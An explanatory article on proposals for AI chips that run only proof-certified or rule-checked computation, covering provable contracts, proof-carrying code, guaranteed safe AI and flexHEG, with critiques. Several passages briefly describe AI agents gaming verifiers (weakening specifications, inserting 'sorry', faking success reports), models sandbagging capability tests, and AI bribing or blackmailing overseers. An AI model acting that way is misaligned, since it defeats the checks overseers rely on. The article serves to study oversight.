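# Proposals for AI hardware that runs only certified computation, from provable contracts to flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

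## What it means for hardware to run only certified programs

Proof-gated compute is computing hardware that runs a program only after checking a proof that the program meets a stated rule. Ordinary chips, including the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most AI work, execute whatever instructions their owners load. Since 2023, several overlapping groups of researchers have proposed changing this for the most powerful chips, so that a chip would, for example, refuse a training run without evidence that the run stayed within agreed safety limits. The appeal is that a chip that cannot run a forbidden program restrains even users who neither respect the law nor fear the penalty for breaking it.

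The proposals all promise a "guarantee", but they differ a good deal over what that means. In some, it is a formal proof, a series of logical steps that a machine can check, that a program will never break a rule. In others, it is a signed statement from a device about how much computation it has measured. These guarantees cover different things and fail in different ways. Formal proof is the older idea, and the later designs are easiest to understand as departures from it.

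### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal specification is a rule written in mathematical language, precise enough for a machine to test a program against it. "Do no harm" is not a formal specification, but according to the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, "Nobody gets into this computer without valid credentials" can quite easily be turned into one. Their paper *Provably safe systems* (2023) sets out the first of the main proposals.

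A formal proof that a program meets its specification starts from accepted axioms, and every later line follows from earlier ones by a rule from a fixed list. A proof checker confirms line by line that each rule is used correctly, which requires no understanding of what the proof is about. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of Metamath, a proof system with a checker of about 300 lines of Python. The checker can handle any proof in ZFC, the axioms on which almost all of mathematics rests, in time proportional to the proof's length.

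Finding a proof can take far longer than checking one. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. With an alphabet of just two symbols, there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of length 100, or about 10³⁰. A machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need some 40 billion years to try them all, whereas checking any one takes around a hundred small steps.

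Nobody searches that way in practice. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that splitting the goal into two shorter ones makes the search much faster. Two separate searches over strings of length 50 involve 2⁵⁰ + 2⁵⁰ candidates, which the same machine would exhaust in under forty minutes. But someone has to guess the right halfway point, which takes mathematical insight. In 2023 they expected AI to supply that insight soon, as it had already done for the enormous search spaces of chess and Go. The division of labour they had in mind is now in practical use. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents write all the code and all the proofs, the researchers assume that any of it may be wrong, and a small fixed program checks every theorem.

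The origin of a proof does not matter, because a hostile or incompetent author can waste computing time but cannot make a false theorem pass, provided that the checker is correct. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose this rule for powerful AI: "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." They say people need to understand only the checker and the specification, not the proof.

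The specification is the weaker of those two supports. Adam Chlipala writes in *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* that a proof is only as good as the theorem it proves. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* lists ways an AI agent rewarded for a passing verdict can cheat. The agent can weaken the specification until it is trivial, insert a keyword ("sorry" in the proof tool Isabelle) that makes the tool accept a step without proof, exploit a bug in the checker, or report a success that no check supports. Easy checking shrinks the part of the system that people have to trust, but they still have to guard that part.

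### Proof-carrying code

The practice of shipping a program with a proof of its safety dates from the 1990s. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed proof-carrying code so that an operating system could accept small programs from untrusted sources and run them inside its kernel, the privileged core where one stray memory access can crash the whole machine. The receiving system publishes a safety policy. The programmer compiles the program, proves that the compiled code obeys the policy, and attaches the proof. The system checks the proof once and can then run the code any number of times without monitoring it.

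Necula and Lee tried this on network packet filters, small programs that select which incoming data to pass on. Checking a proof took between 1 and 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran faster than those made safe by the other methods of the day, because they needed no safety checks while running. They reported that the main practical difficulty was generating the proofs.

A loop that adds up the *n* numbers in an array *a* is enough to show how it works:

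```
i := 0
sum := 0
while i < n:
    sum := sum + a[i]
    i := i + 1
```

The array's elements are a[0] to a[n−1]. Suppose the safety policy allows the program to read a[i] only when 0 ≤ i < n, because the program should not read memory outside that range. The *precondition* is what the program may assume at the start, which here is that the array has n elements and that n ≥ 0. Since n could be any size, a proof cannot check the passes of the loop one by one. The programmer therefore supplies an *invariant*, a statement that is true when the program reaches the loop and again after every pass. For this loop, 0 ≤ i ≤ n is a sufficient invariant.

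A mechanical procedure then combines the code, the policy and these annotations into a formula, the *verification condition*. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. In this case it has three parts:

- On arrival at the loop: if n ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n.
- At the read of a[i]: if 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n.
- After one pass: if 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i < n, then 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n.

Each part is simple arithmetic about whole numbers. The proof spells out the steps, the checker confirms them, and the result holds for arrays of every length. The introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, works through a very similar loop and notes that the running program doesn't need to test whether each read is in range, because the proof has already shown that it is.

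Suppose the programmer mistakenly writes `i <= n` in the loop test. The loop makes one pass too many and reads a[n], which does not exist. To show that the read is safe, a proof would have to derive i < n from i ≤ n, which fails when i = n. No such proof exists, so the program cannot pass the checker. A language that relies on run-time checks catches the same kind of mistake later. The Viper Project's *Verifying programs with arrays* gives an example in Go, where the faulty program crashes when it reaches the bad read, while a verifier flags the index before the program runs.

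To stop every bad program, a system of this kind also rejects some correct ones. If the programmer keeps the right loop but gives the invariant as 0 ≤ i < n, the last pass takes *i* from n − 1 to *n* and breaks the invariant, so the checker rejects a program that would have done no harm. The checker also rejects a correct program that arrives without a proof, because it does not try to find one.

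Someone could try to cheat by attaching a valid proof of an easier theorem. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, the fuller account from 1997, Necula prevents this by having the receiving system compute the verification condition itself from the code it received. The attached proof must prove exactly that formula, so most tampering with the code or the proof produces an error. Necula observed that in the few cases where an altered package still passes, the altered code is also safe.

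"Safe" here means that the program obeys the policy. If an attacker changes the plus sign in the `sum` line to a minus, every read stays in range and the proof is still valid, but the total is wrong. If the attacker deletes the line `i := i + 1`, the loop reads a[0] forever without breaking any memory rule. Ruling out an endless loop requires an additional proof that some quantity (here n − i) shrinks with each pass and cannot fall below zero. A chip meant to enforce a cap on total computation would need proofs of this kind, because memory safety does not limit how long a program runs.

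Proof-carrying code also differs from the more common practice of cryptographic signing. A signature shows who supplied a program. Chlipala recalls the event-stream incident, in which a new maintainer took over a popular JavaScript package and added a vulnerability that appeared only in particular circumstances involving bitcoin. Checking the source did not help, because the package came from its proper source. A proof protects the recipient even when the supplier is a stranger. The idea has recently returned for AI coding assistants. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a newsletter issue, describes a scheme in which the company's large computers produce code along with a proof of a chosen safety property, and the user's small computer checks the proof.

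### Moving the check into the hardware

In Necula and Lee's setting, the party that runs the check also benefits from it, so the owner of the operating system has every reason to leave it on. With AI hardware, the GPU's owner may be the one who wants to run the forbidden program, while the check exists for everyone else's benefit. A checker in ordinary software would be useless against such an owner, who could just install a different operating system. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* excludes attacks on the hardware, the operating system and the build machine. That is reasonable for a software project, but anyone designing proof-gated compute has to address those attacks.

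Tegmark and Omohundro define provably compliant hardware as hardware controlled by a "provable contract", a rule that secure hardware checks before it allows an action. A GPU of this type should be able to run only proof-carrying code that meets the GPU's specification. In outline, a program arrives with a proof, a protected checker tests the proof against the rule, and the instructions reach the processor only if the proof is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro expect little loss of speed, because the system can store a record of the proofs it has checked and so needs to verify each program only once.

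Tegmark and Omohundro compare this restriction to a law of physics, saying that such hardware could no more run non-compliant code than the universe could contain a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is fair for software, since a program can't bypass the chip it runs on, but a person with laboratory equipment can get around the restriction by opening the chip and altering it. They acknowledge this and call for sensors that detect tampering and circuits that then erase the chip's cryptographic keys. They also list a formal theory of tamper detection among the problems still to solve.

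Tegmark and Omohundro would lock down nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then the GPUs that run advanced AI. One threat they describe is an AI model that has already escaped its developer's control. They cite a language model from Meta that leaked within a week of its release to academic researchers and then spread over file-sharing networks. A company cannot recall such copies, but if all powerful hardware required a proof, nobody could use them without supplying one. This works only if the requirement covers all such hardware, so they want it to be mandatory for every provider.

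### The documents and their authors

Tegmark and Omohundro trace the approach to their own earlier work. One source is Omohundro's *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, which they call a 2013 paper, although their reference list dates its journal publication to July 2014. Omohundro had posted parts of the preprint in February 2013. One of these, *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, describes mathematical proof as the best technique then available for guaranteeing safety. The paper proposed starting with limited systems that people could prove safe, then using them to help build more powerful ones. The other source is Tegmark's 2018 talk "Intelligible Intelligence", at the AI conference IJCAI. The joint paper takes up the talk's theme of AI that people can understand, proposing to extract the algorithms that neural networks have learned and rewrite them as ordinary,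 provable code.

*Provably safe systems*, published in September 2023, proposes a worldwide industry standard under which powerful hardware and operating systems would run only programs that carry proofs that they comply with a specification. The specification would be more demanding where the risk is higher. The paper counts only proofs as guarantees. It treats tests and evaluations as necessary but never sufficient, because a test can reveal a problem but cannot show that none exists.

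Tegmark and Omohundro also wrote a broader position paper with Dalrymple, Skalse and thirteen others, published in May 2024. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for high-risk AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee. A verifier would work out this guarantee from a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. Hardware is a small part of the paper, but one example is a data centre that has to respect legal limits on computation and keep unauthorised programs off its machines.

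They also use a looser notion of a guarantee. It can be a formal proof, a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that approaches the correct value with more computation. Such an estimate could still be far off when someone has to decide whether to switch the system on. They grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and reserve the phrase "strong guarantees" for level 8 and above, where the verifier can at least quantify how much it has left uncovered.

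The next document, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), is a short memo from August 2024. It names no authors and is hosted on the website of Yoshua Bengio, one of the seventeen. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's call for grant applications, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), describes the memo as a condensed version of a longer interim report. That report is *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024).

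The memo requires that any technically workable way around the on-chip check permanently disable the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The suggested checks include counting the operations in a planned computation and reading the chip's performance counters, but the memo does not require a proof for each program. In the memo, "certified" refers to cryptographic certification of the chip's firmware.

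The fullest account of flexHEG is a three-part report commissioned by ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. All three parts are dated April 2025 and went online that June.

- Part I, the overview, is by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. It proposes pairing AI chips with a "guarantee processor", which verifies claims about how the chips are used and can also enforce rules, inside a casing that detects tampering.
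- Part II, on engineering, is by Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.
- Part III, on agreements between states, is by Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

David Dalrymple and Nora Ammann connect this report to the earlier work on proof. Both helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the interim report and Part I, which credits Dalrymple with the original flexHEG concept. Both gave ARIA as their affiliation in the interim report, so the agency that paid for the study also employed them. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote none of the flexHEG reports.

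Dalrymple originally proposed a device with flawless software that would enforce an agreed set of rules automatically and report to nobody. In an appendix to Part I, Petrie and colleagues later judged that key parts of this were probably infeasible, at least in early versions, because a chip cannot observe malicious intent and many safety properties have no definition precise enough for an automatic check. They keep enforcement as an option but give at least as much attention to verification, in which the device issues signed "receipts" for the work it has done.

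A rule might forbid any training run from exceeding a certain number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual measure of computation. A proof would show before the run began that the program could not exceed the limit on any input. A receipt is a signed record of a counter's reading, so an outsider has to trust that the counter was accurate and that nobody has extracted the device's signing key. A false receipt signed with a stolen key looks exactly like a true one. Anyone who doubts a proof can check it again on their own machine, but to check a receipt the same way they would have to repeat the computation.

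Some people who follow this research have grown wary of its vocabulary. The newsletter that had reported on proofs for coding assistants dropped the name "Progress in GSAI" at the end of 2025. One reason the editor gave in *Can we secure AI with formal methods* was that the word "guarantee" does not bring to mind "swiss cheese", the usual image for several imperfect layers of defence.

The flexHEG designs may still use formal proof more narrowly, to secure the guard's own software. In *flexHEG*, a February talk, Dalrymple (2025) cited HACMS, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that engineers can build software with no exploitable bugs. Proving one small, fixed program correct is a much smaller task than producing a proof for every program that an AI chip will ever run.

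## Writing the rule that hardware must enforce

A proof checker can confirm that a program obeys a rule, but somebody has to write the rule first. This was easy for the loop that added up an array. The rule allowed the program to read a[i] only when 0 ≤ i < n, and it referred only to things inside the computer. Proponents of proof-gated compute want it to help prevent pandemics, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI, which happen outside the computer. A rule about these has to connect a chip's instructions to their effects in the world, and the proposals differ mainly in how much of that connection they try to express mathematically.

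### From passwords to human values

Tegmark and Omohundro define a *provably compliant system* as anything that provably meets a formal specification, whether it is hardware, software, a social arrangement or a mixture of them. Within such systems, provable contracts determine what a physical device may do.

Provable contracts are a proposed generalisation of "smart contracts", programs on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls) that carry out a transaction when certain conditions hold. A smart contract typically moves cryptocurrency, whereas a provable contract could control a drone, a robot, a factory or a GPU. Before the device acts, secure hardware checks the evidence the contract requires. This may be a proof attached to a program, a cryptographic signature, which shows who approved the action, or a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true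 without revealing the data behind it. Some provable contracts are therefore much harder to write than others, as "act only if the action is safe" is compared with "act only with the safety board's signature".

Provable meta-contracts sit above ordinary provable contracts and limit how people may create or change them. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples become progressively harder to formalise. One meta-contract might define a voting procedure for updating a contract, which is a matter of counting ballots. Another might require contracts to obey local laws, many of which use words such as "reasonable" that courts interpret case by case. At the top, a meta-contract "might encode basic human values that all PCs [provable contracts] must satisfy", but Tegmark and Omohundro do not define those values formally.

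They recommend starting with problems that already have clear specifications, such as keeping intruders without valid credentials out of computers, securing blockchains and protecting private data, before trying to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct". Much remains to be done on these simpler problems. They note that for 15 years the code that guarded US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000. They want people to keep writing the specifications, with AI helping to make sure that nothing is missing, and they expect the social design of contracts to take "enormous work".

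The proposed political model for the rule is drug approval. A company has to prove to experts at the FDA, the US regulator, that a new drug meets standards set by society. AI developers would face similar standards, but the hardware would enforce them automatically. The comparison leaves out that an FDA reviewer can ask for another trial after noticing a danger the standards didn't foresee. A proof checker applies the rule exactly as written, so whoever writes the rule has to anticipate such dangers.

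Tegmark and Omohundro's most detailed illustration is a bioterrorist attack, a scenario they borrow from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. A terrorist group uses AI to design a deadly virus and plan its manufacture, hires a laboratory to synthesise the DNA, disperses the virus with AI-controlled drones, and spreads its message through AI on social media. They say that provably safe infrastructure could stop the attack at every stage:

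- AI for biochemical design would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans.
- GPUs in data centres would run only AI programs with a safety certificate.
- Chip factories would sell only GPUs with provable safety checks.
- DNA synthesisers would operate only with a proof of safety.
- Drones would fly only with a proof of safety.
- Bots could not manipulate the media, because they would lack proof of being human.

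The rule for chip factories applies to hardware that engineers can examine before it leaves the building, but the rule for DNA synthesisers, read literally, depends on what a molecule will do inside a human body. Tegmark and Omohundro use the word "safe" for DNA, drones and AI programs without defining it for any of them.

*Regulating AGI*, a 2025 essay by Omohundro, defines provable contracts more exactly. People write the contract in a formal language such as Lean, which mathematicians use for machine-checkable proofs. Each participant proposes an action and attaches a proof that the action meets the contract's terms. Software on secure hardware or a blockchain checks the proof and carries out the action if and only if the proof is valid. The contract thus controls which of an AI system's proposed actions take effect. Omohundro prefers this to keeping "humans in the loop" because people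 think too slowly to supervise such systems and an AI could bribe or blackmail them. People would set the contract's terms instead, and the courts would have to fit these contracts into existing contract law.

Omohundro claims that a provable contract can express any constraint that someone can state precisely. The essay gives the example of a rule against "Row Hammer" attacks, in which a program accesses memory in particular patterns until stored bits flip. Some memory chips and some Nvidia GPUs are vulnerable to these attacks, so Omohundro wants code for such hardware to come with a proof that it never produces those patterns. Like the rule for the array, this one is about memory addresses.

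For less clear-cut subjects, Omohundro relies on "autoformalisation", in which AI translates textbooks and manuals into formal language. The formal version tends to be 4 to 10 times as long as the original, which a machine can handle without much difficulty. But translation only helps if the textbook already contains the rule. If biologists cannot say in English which DNA sequences are harmless, translating their books into Lean will not provide the answer.

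### Adding a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues' three-part scheme for guaranteed safe AI addresses the gap between what a computer does and what happens as a result. A world model predicts what would happen in the world after a given output from the AI. A safety specification states which of those outcomes are acceptable. A verifier determines whether the AI will meet the specification, or how likely it is to do so, if the world behaves as the model describes. They point out that without a world model, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, while many of the rules people want are about outcomes.

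A small invented case shows how the parts fit together. Suppose an AI controls the power supply to a chip, and the specification is that the chip must never get hotter than 85 °C. The AI's output is a number of watts, so the rule cannot apply to it directly. The world model supplies the link. It might say that in each minute the chip loses a tenth of the difference between its own temperature and the room's 25 °C, and gains at most 0.01 °C per watt. If the AI can never set the power above 600 watts, the verifier can reason as follows:

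- At 85 °C, the chip loses (85 − 25)/10 = 6 °C in a minute.
- It gains at most 600 × 0.01 = 6 °C in the same minute, so it gets no hotter.
- From any lower temperature T, the next reading is at most 0.9T + 2.5 + 6, which is below 85.

In the model, a chip that starts at or below 85 °C therefore never exceeds that temperature. But if a fan fails and the chip sheds heat half as fast, its temperature at full power climbs towards 145 °C. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover this case because it assumes a working fan.

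Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model with a formal proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The array rule comes close to level 5, provided the chip executes its instructions correctly.

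Their scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7. Level 3 consists of handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express formally, and level 7 would capture everything humans might want in all contexts. They illustrate the difficulty of the upper levels with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the world model would need an enormous amount of detail. A rule against advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful avoids this problem but requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable stand-in for harm may work well until a capable system starts optimising for it, after which it can stop tracking actual harm.

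They also list some "low-hanging fruit" that needs no elaborate specification or world model. Examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that works only inside a permitted area, stops working after a set time, or has a remote throttle or kill switch. They expect that such restrictions may be feasible even if the most ambitious parts of their programme are not.

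In the data-centre example, the specification requires compliance with legal limits on computation, efficient allocation of computing power according to business agreements, and protection against break-ins. The world model covers the separation between customers, the allocation of resources and the cryptographically secured hardware. An AI trained within these limits would run the centre. The outline models the centre itself but not what customers' programs do once they leave it. A customer could therefore train a dangerous model on properly purchased computing power while staying within the legal limits.

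### The rules proposed for flexHEGs

The designers of flexHEGs start with what a device can observe. Petrie and colleagues describe many rules that a guarantee processor could enforce. The table lists the main ones and what a user who obeyed each rule could still do. "Weights" in the table are the numbers that a model has learned in training, which anyone needs to run a copy.

| Rule | What the device checks | What an obedient user could still do |
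|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set number of FLOP | A count of operations | Train a dangerous model below the limit |
| Large computations need a current licence | The licence and its expiry date | Misuse a licensed computation |
| Chips work only in approved places | Distance from trusted landmarks | Misuse a chip in an approved place |
| Large training runs include standard tests | Whether the tests ran, and the scores | Train the model to do badly on the tests |
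| Weights leave the chip only in encrypted form, for approved devices | Encryption keys and the identity of the receiving device | Get harmful help that the model's safeguards fail to block |
| Large training runs need several states' approval | The states' signatures | Run anything those states approve |

Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees treat data much as they treat FLOP, though mainly as something to verify. A guarantee processor could count how much data went into a model, or record a digital fingerprint of each dataset so that the developer can later prove to an auditor which datasets it used.

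These rules are far easier to write down than "provably safe for humans" because each one refers to a count, a date, a distance, a key, a signature or a test result. The rule about weights may offer the most protection, because it could keep a model permanently on devices that run it with its safeguards in place. But no rule in the table defines harm. A FLOP limit is a proxy for danger, on the theory that the most capable models take the most computation to train, and it has the weakness that Dalrymple and colleagues describe in all such proxies. Developers who face a cap have a strong incentive to look for ways to get more capability out of each operation, and as those methods improve, the cap becomes a worse measure of danger. Petrie and colleagues propose to address this by making the rules updatable.

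Some of Petrie and colleagues' suggestions address safety more directly. A device could stop a training run if the model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities passes a threshold, or enforce a low computation limit on especially risky types of model. They call it "a very difficult open problem" to design tests that still work when a developer has trained the model to underperform on them. The limit on risky types of model depends on research to identify which types are risky, and they can only hope that this research will succeed.

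### Whether a proof can cover the outside world

Critics have focused on the more ambitious rules. Nora Ammann, who worked on both guaranteed safe AI and flexHEGs, collected their arguments and replied to them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann found Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds the most substantive critics.

Dickson first objects that a proof applies only to a model of the world, not to the world itself. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not crash the software. The overheating chip in the earlier example is a smaller case of the same problem.

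He also argues that the worst threats are too complex to model. Predicting precisely what a new virus will do to a person, he says, would require simulating the virus and the whole human body. Researchers are very far from simulating the body's roughly 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, and they chose a "minimal" cell because it is simpler than a human one.

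Dickson adds that even with perfect equations, the modeller would need detailed data about the body's starting state, which nobody has. Dalrymple and colleagues had raised this difficulty in a footnote, accepting that physics alone cannot show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer those facts from observations and to allow generously for uncertainty.

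Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users, and broadly favours formal methods. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* distinguishes between the properties people want, the specification that describes them, the program that implements the specification, and reality, with a gap at each step. Hatfield-Dodds argues that adding a world model does not close the last gap, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. In that case, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort on threat modelling, by listing the things that might go wrong and asking directly why they would or wouldn't happen.

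An example from a commenter under Dickson's critique suggests that rules about software can be hard to write formally, just as rules about biology can. It is possible to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But suppose the rule is that the program must never trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. The trigger might be a series of ordinary requests. To write that rule formally, the author would need a description of every server the program might contact, including bugs that nobody has found yet. A ban on all network traffic would be easy to write and would work, but it would also rule out most useful programs. The difficulty arises because the harm depends on things the rule's author cannot list, not because of messy physics, since servers are as digital as the program.

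In a comment under Ammann's post, Omohundro gives the general answer that engineers can design systems so that proofs are possible, rather than trying to prove things about arbitrary systems. Chip designers already do this when they follow layout rules that make circuits behave predictably. For the database server, this means proving that the server withstands any request, rather than that every visitor is harmless. That is a much better rule because the server's owner has the server's code, but it doesn't help with the old servers that people are still running.

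Tegmark and Omohundro also have a theoretical reason for insisting on proof. Under Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that holds in every situation consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that a safety property with no proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI may find out how. This inference is fair for a chip with a finite number of states and a complete formal description, but weaker for a molecule in a human body, where the lack of a proof may only mean that the axioms leave out too much biology.

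Ammann replies to Dickson that a model can be useful without being exact. It needs to be a "sound overapproximation", which allows for everything that could happen and perhaps for some things that couldn't. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 45. The chip example relied on this when it assumed a gain of *at most* 0.01 °C per watt. Such a model does not need complete starting data either, because a range will do. Ammann would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events and switches to a more cautious mode when they diverge. In the chip example, a thermometer would reveal the broken fan.

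Dalrymple and colleagues show how to include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If a proof covers n steps and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the real system stays safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The formula is sound, but a value for ε can only come from comparing the model with the world, so the guarantee depends on measurement even if the rest of it is rigorous.

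In the comments on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds dismissed the idea that anyone could build overapproximations that are both sound and informative enough to be useful, and called the programme "vaporware" until someone demonstrates it. Hatfield-Dodds also thought that a real guarantee would make a monitor pointless. Ammann has the better argument about the monitor, because the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is.

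Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed settings when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about powerful general AI when they argue that it is needed. This complaint is harder to answer. Ammann limits the approach to areas with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and says that it doesn't suit chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. Ammann argues that secure infrastructure would still remove many of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. That may be true, but securing infrastructure is a more modest goal than building a GPU that runs only safe AI.

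### The dispute over DNA synthesis

The sharpest argument has been over the rule for DNA synthesisers. Hatfield-Dodds took Tegmark and Omohundro to mean that the machine must verify that a sequence is safe for humans, and said this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Scientists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

Omohundro replied under Ammann's post that "we certainly weren't proposing some kind of automatic system" for deciding which sequences are safe. A biosafety board, for example, would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would provably refuse to make anything else. A commenter under Dickson's critique similarly defended Dalrymple and colleagues, saying that they had written about synthesisers that cannot make *certain pathogens* and that Dickson had attacked a much broader claim.

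The defence is only partly right. The 2023 paper refers to designs "provably safe for humans" and does not mention a list of permitted sequences in the bioterrorism scenario. Dalrymple and colleagues include the narrow version among their low-hanging fruit, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe an AI that uses a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify whether a given sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. The critics were therefore responding to a broad claim that proponents had made. They were right that it is far out of reach, and Omohundro's reply in effect abandons it.

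The narrow versions are quite practical because the machine only has to compare one string of letters with others, but both handle new sequences badly. A machine that refuses known pathogens will make a new, unlisted one, while a machine that makes only approved sequences will refuse a new medicine until the board has examined it. In both cases, scientists decide what is dangerous as usual, from experiments and experience, and the proof shows only that the machine follows their decision.

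Ammann suggests a rule between a list and a full simulation. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to model every pairing of a protein the virus encodes with a protein on the surface of human cells, and find that none lets the virus in. Each model would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of only 100 nanometres. The rule is an overapproximation, because it would also block some useful gene therapies that enter cells by the same routes. This is a clever way to shrink the problem, although Ammann admits that the full screening system is beyond present capabilities. Someone would still have to show that the protein models are accurate, which is Hatfield-Dodds's objection again. The test also covers only infection, whereas the broader rule in the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues includes toxic chemicals.

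### Which rules survive

To survive these objections, a rule must refer only to things the device can observe or receive. Passwords, signatures, lists of permitted sequences, licence dates, encryption keys and counts of operations qualify. Limits on a chip's location or working life also qualify if the designers can trust the landmarks and the clock. The voting procedure in a meta-contract qualifies, but the basic human values do not. Required safety tests qualify only in part, because a device can confirm that a test ran and what the score was, but not that the test measures danger.

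In each of the surviving rules, people judge what is safe before the device acts. A board approves a sequence, a regulator issues a licence, or a group of governments sets a FLOP limit. They can get it wrong, and no proof will reveal the mistake, because the hardware only enforces what they decided. The evidence for a particular FLOP limit therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as the proof that a chip enforces it.

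Petrie and colleagues describe a further limit that better specifications would not remove. Whether a computation counts as misuse often depends on what somebody does with the result after it leaves the chip. A device can separate acceptable from unacceptable uses only if the computations differ technically, and sometimes they are identical. For example, if someone uses flexHEG devices to search a computer system for security flaws, nothing in the computation shows whether that person intends to repair the flaws or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could supply some of the context that the chip lacks.

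## Proving that a program keeps the rule

Every program on a proof-gated chip needs a proof that it keeps the rule. Such proofs have always been expensive, and most software companies rely on testing instead. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that tests will not be enough against a powerful AI. In the subtitle of their 2023 paper, they call provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people.

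### The "only path" argument

The argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem. In logic, a *model* of a set of axioms is any structure, real or imaginary, in which all the axioms hold. The theorem implies that a statement that cannot be proved from the axioms is false in at least one model.

Tegmark and Omohundro infer that any safety property without a proof can be violated, because even the largest computer has a finite number of states. A powerful AI may find the flaw, and will exploit it if the AI is malicious or a malicious person controls it. They conclude that people need technology that is provably safe.

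Tegmark and Omohundro argue that someone should write the proof down, because a system could be provably safe without anyone having produced the proof. People would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, both of which an adversary can manipulate. They also consider the usual way of making AI models behave, training them on human ratings of their answers, inadequate against adversaries. They cite a theoretical result that if training makes a bad behaviour rarer without removing it, some prompts will still bring it out. They suggest that the stakes might justify spending $1 trillion or even $50 trillion on provably safe infrastructure. The world's yearly output was about $105 trillion at the time.

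If no proof exists that a finite machine with a complete formal description keeps the rule, then the machine can violate it. This inference doesn't require Gödel's completeness theorem. In principle, someone could list every state the machine can reach and check each one for a violation. If there are none, the list itself proves that the machine keeps the rule.

The inference fails without the finite limit. A program could check every possible proof in ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, and launch a missile if it finds a contradiction. Nearly all mathematicians expect that it would search forever, but by Gödel's *incompleteness* theorem, ZFC cannot prove this if ZFC is consistent. There is then a model of ZFC in which the program launches the missile, but only after a "number" of steps larger than every ordinary number, so no attacker could make this happen. On a real computer, the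 program would run out of memory first, so a proof of safety would exist.

A proof can exist but be impossible to produce in practice. A memory of just 100 bytes has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible states, which is more than 10²⁴⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could list all the states, and a modern AI chip has about a billion times as much memory. Practical proofs avoid listing states by using some regularity in the program. The invariant for the array loop, for example, covered arrays of every length in three lines. But a safe program may not have a regularity that anyone can find.

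An attacker faces the same difficulty, because a violation may exist but be just as hopeless to search for. Computer security depends on this. Suppose the rule is that nobody gets into a computer without having been given its key, a random 128-bit number. This rule cannot strictly be proved, because an outsider might guess the key. But even at a trillion guesses a second for a century, an outsider would have only about one chance in 10¹⁷ of getting in. Cryptographers therefore prove a weaker claim, that an attacker with limited computing power has at most a tiny probability of success. The proof usually assumes that some mathematical problem is hard. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs about hardware to follow the style of cryptography, so their standard of rigour already includes probabilities.

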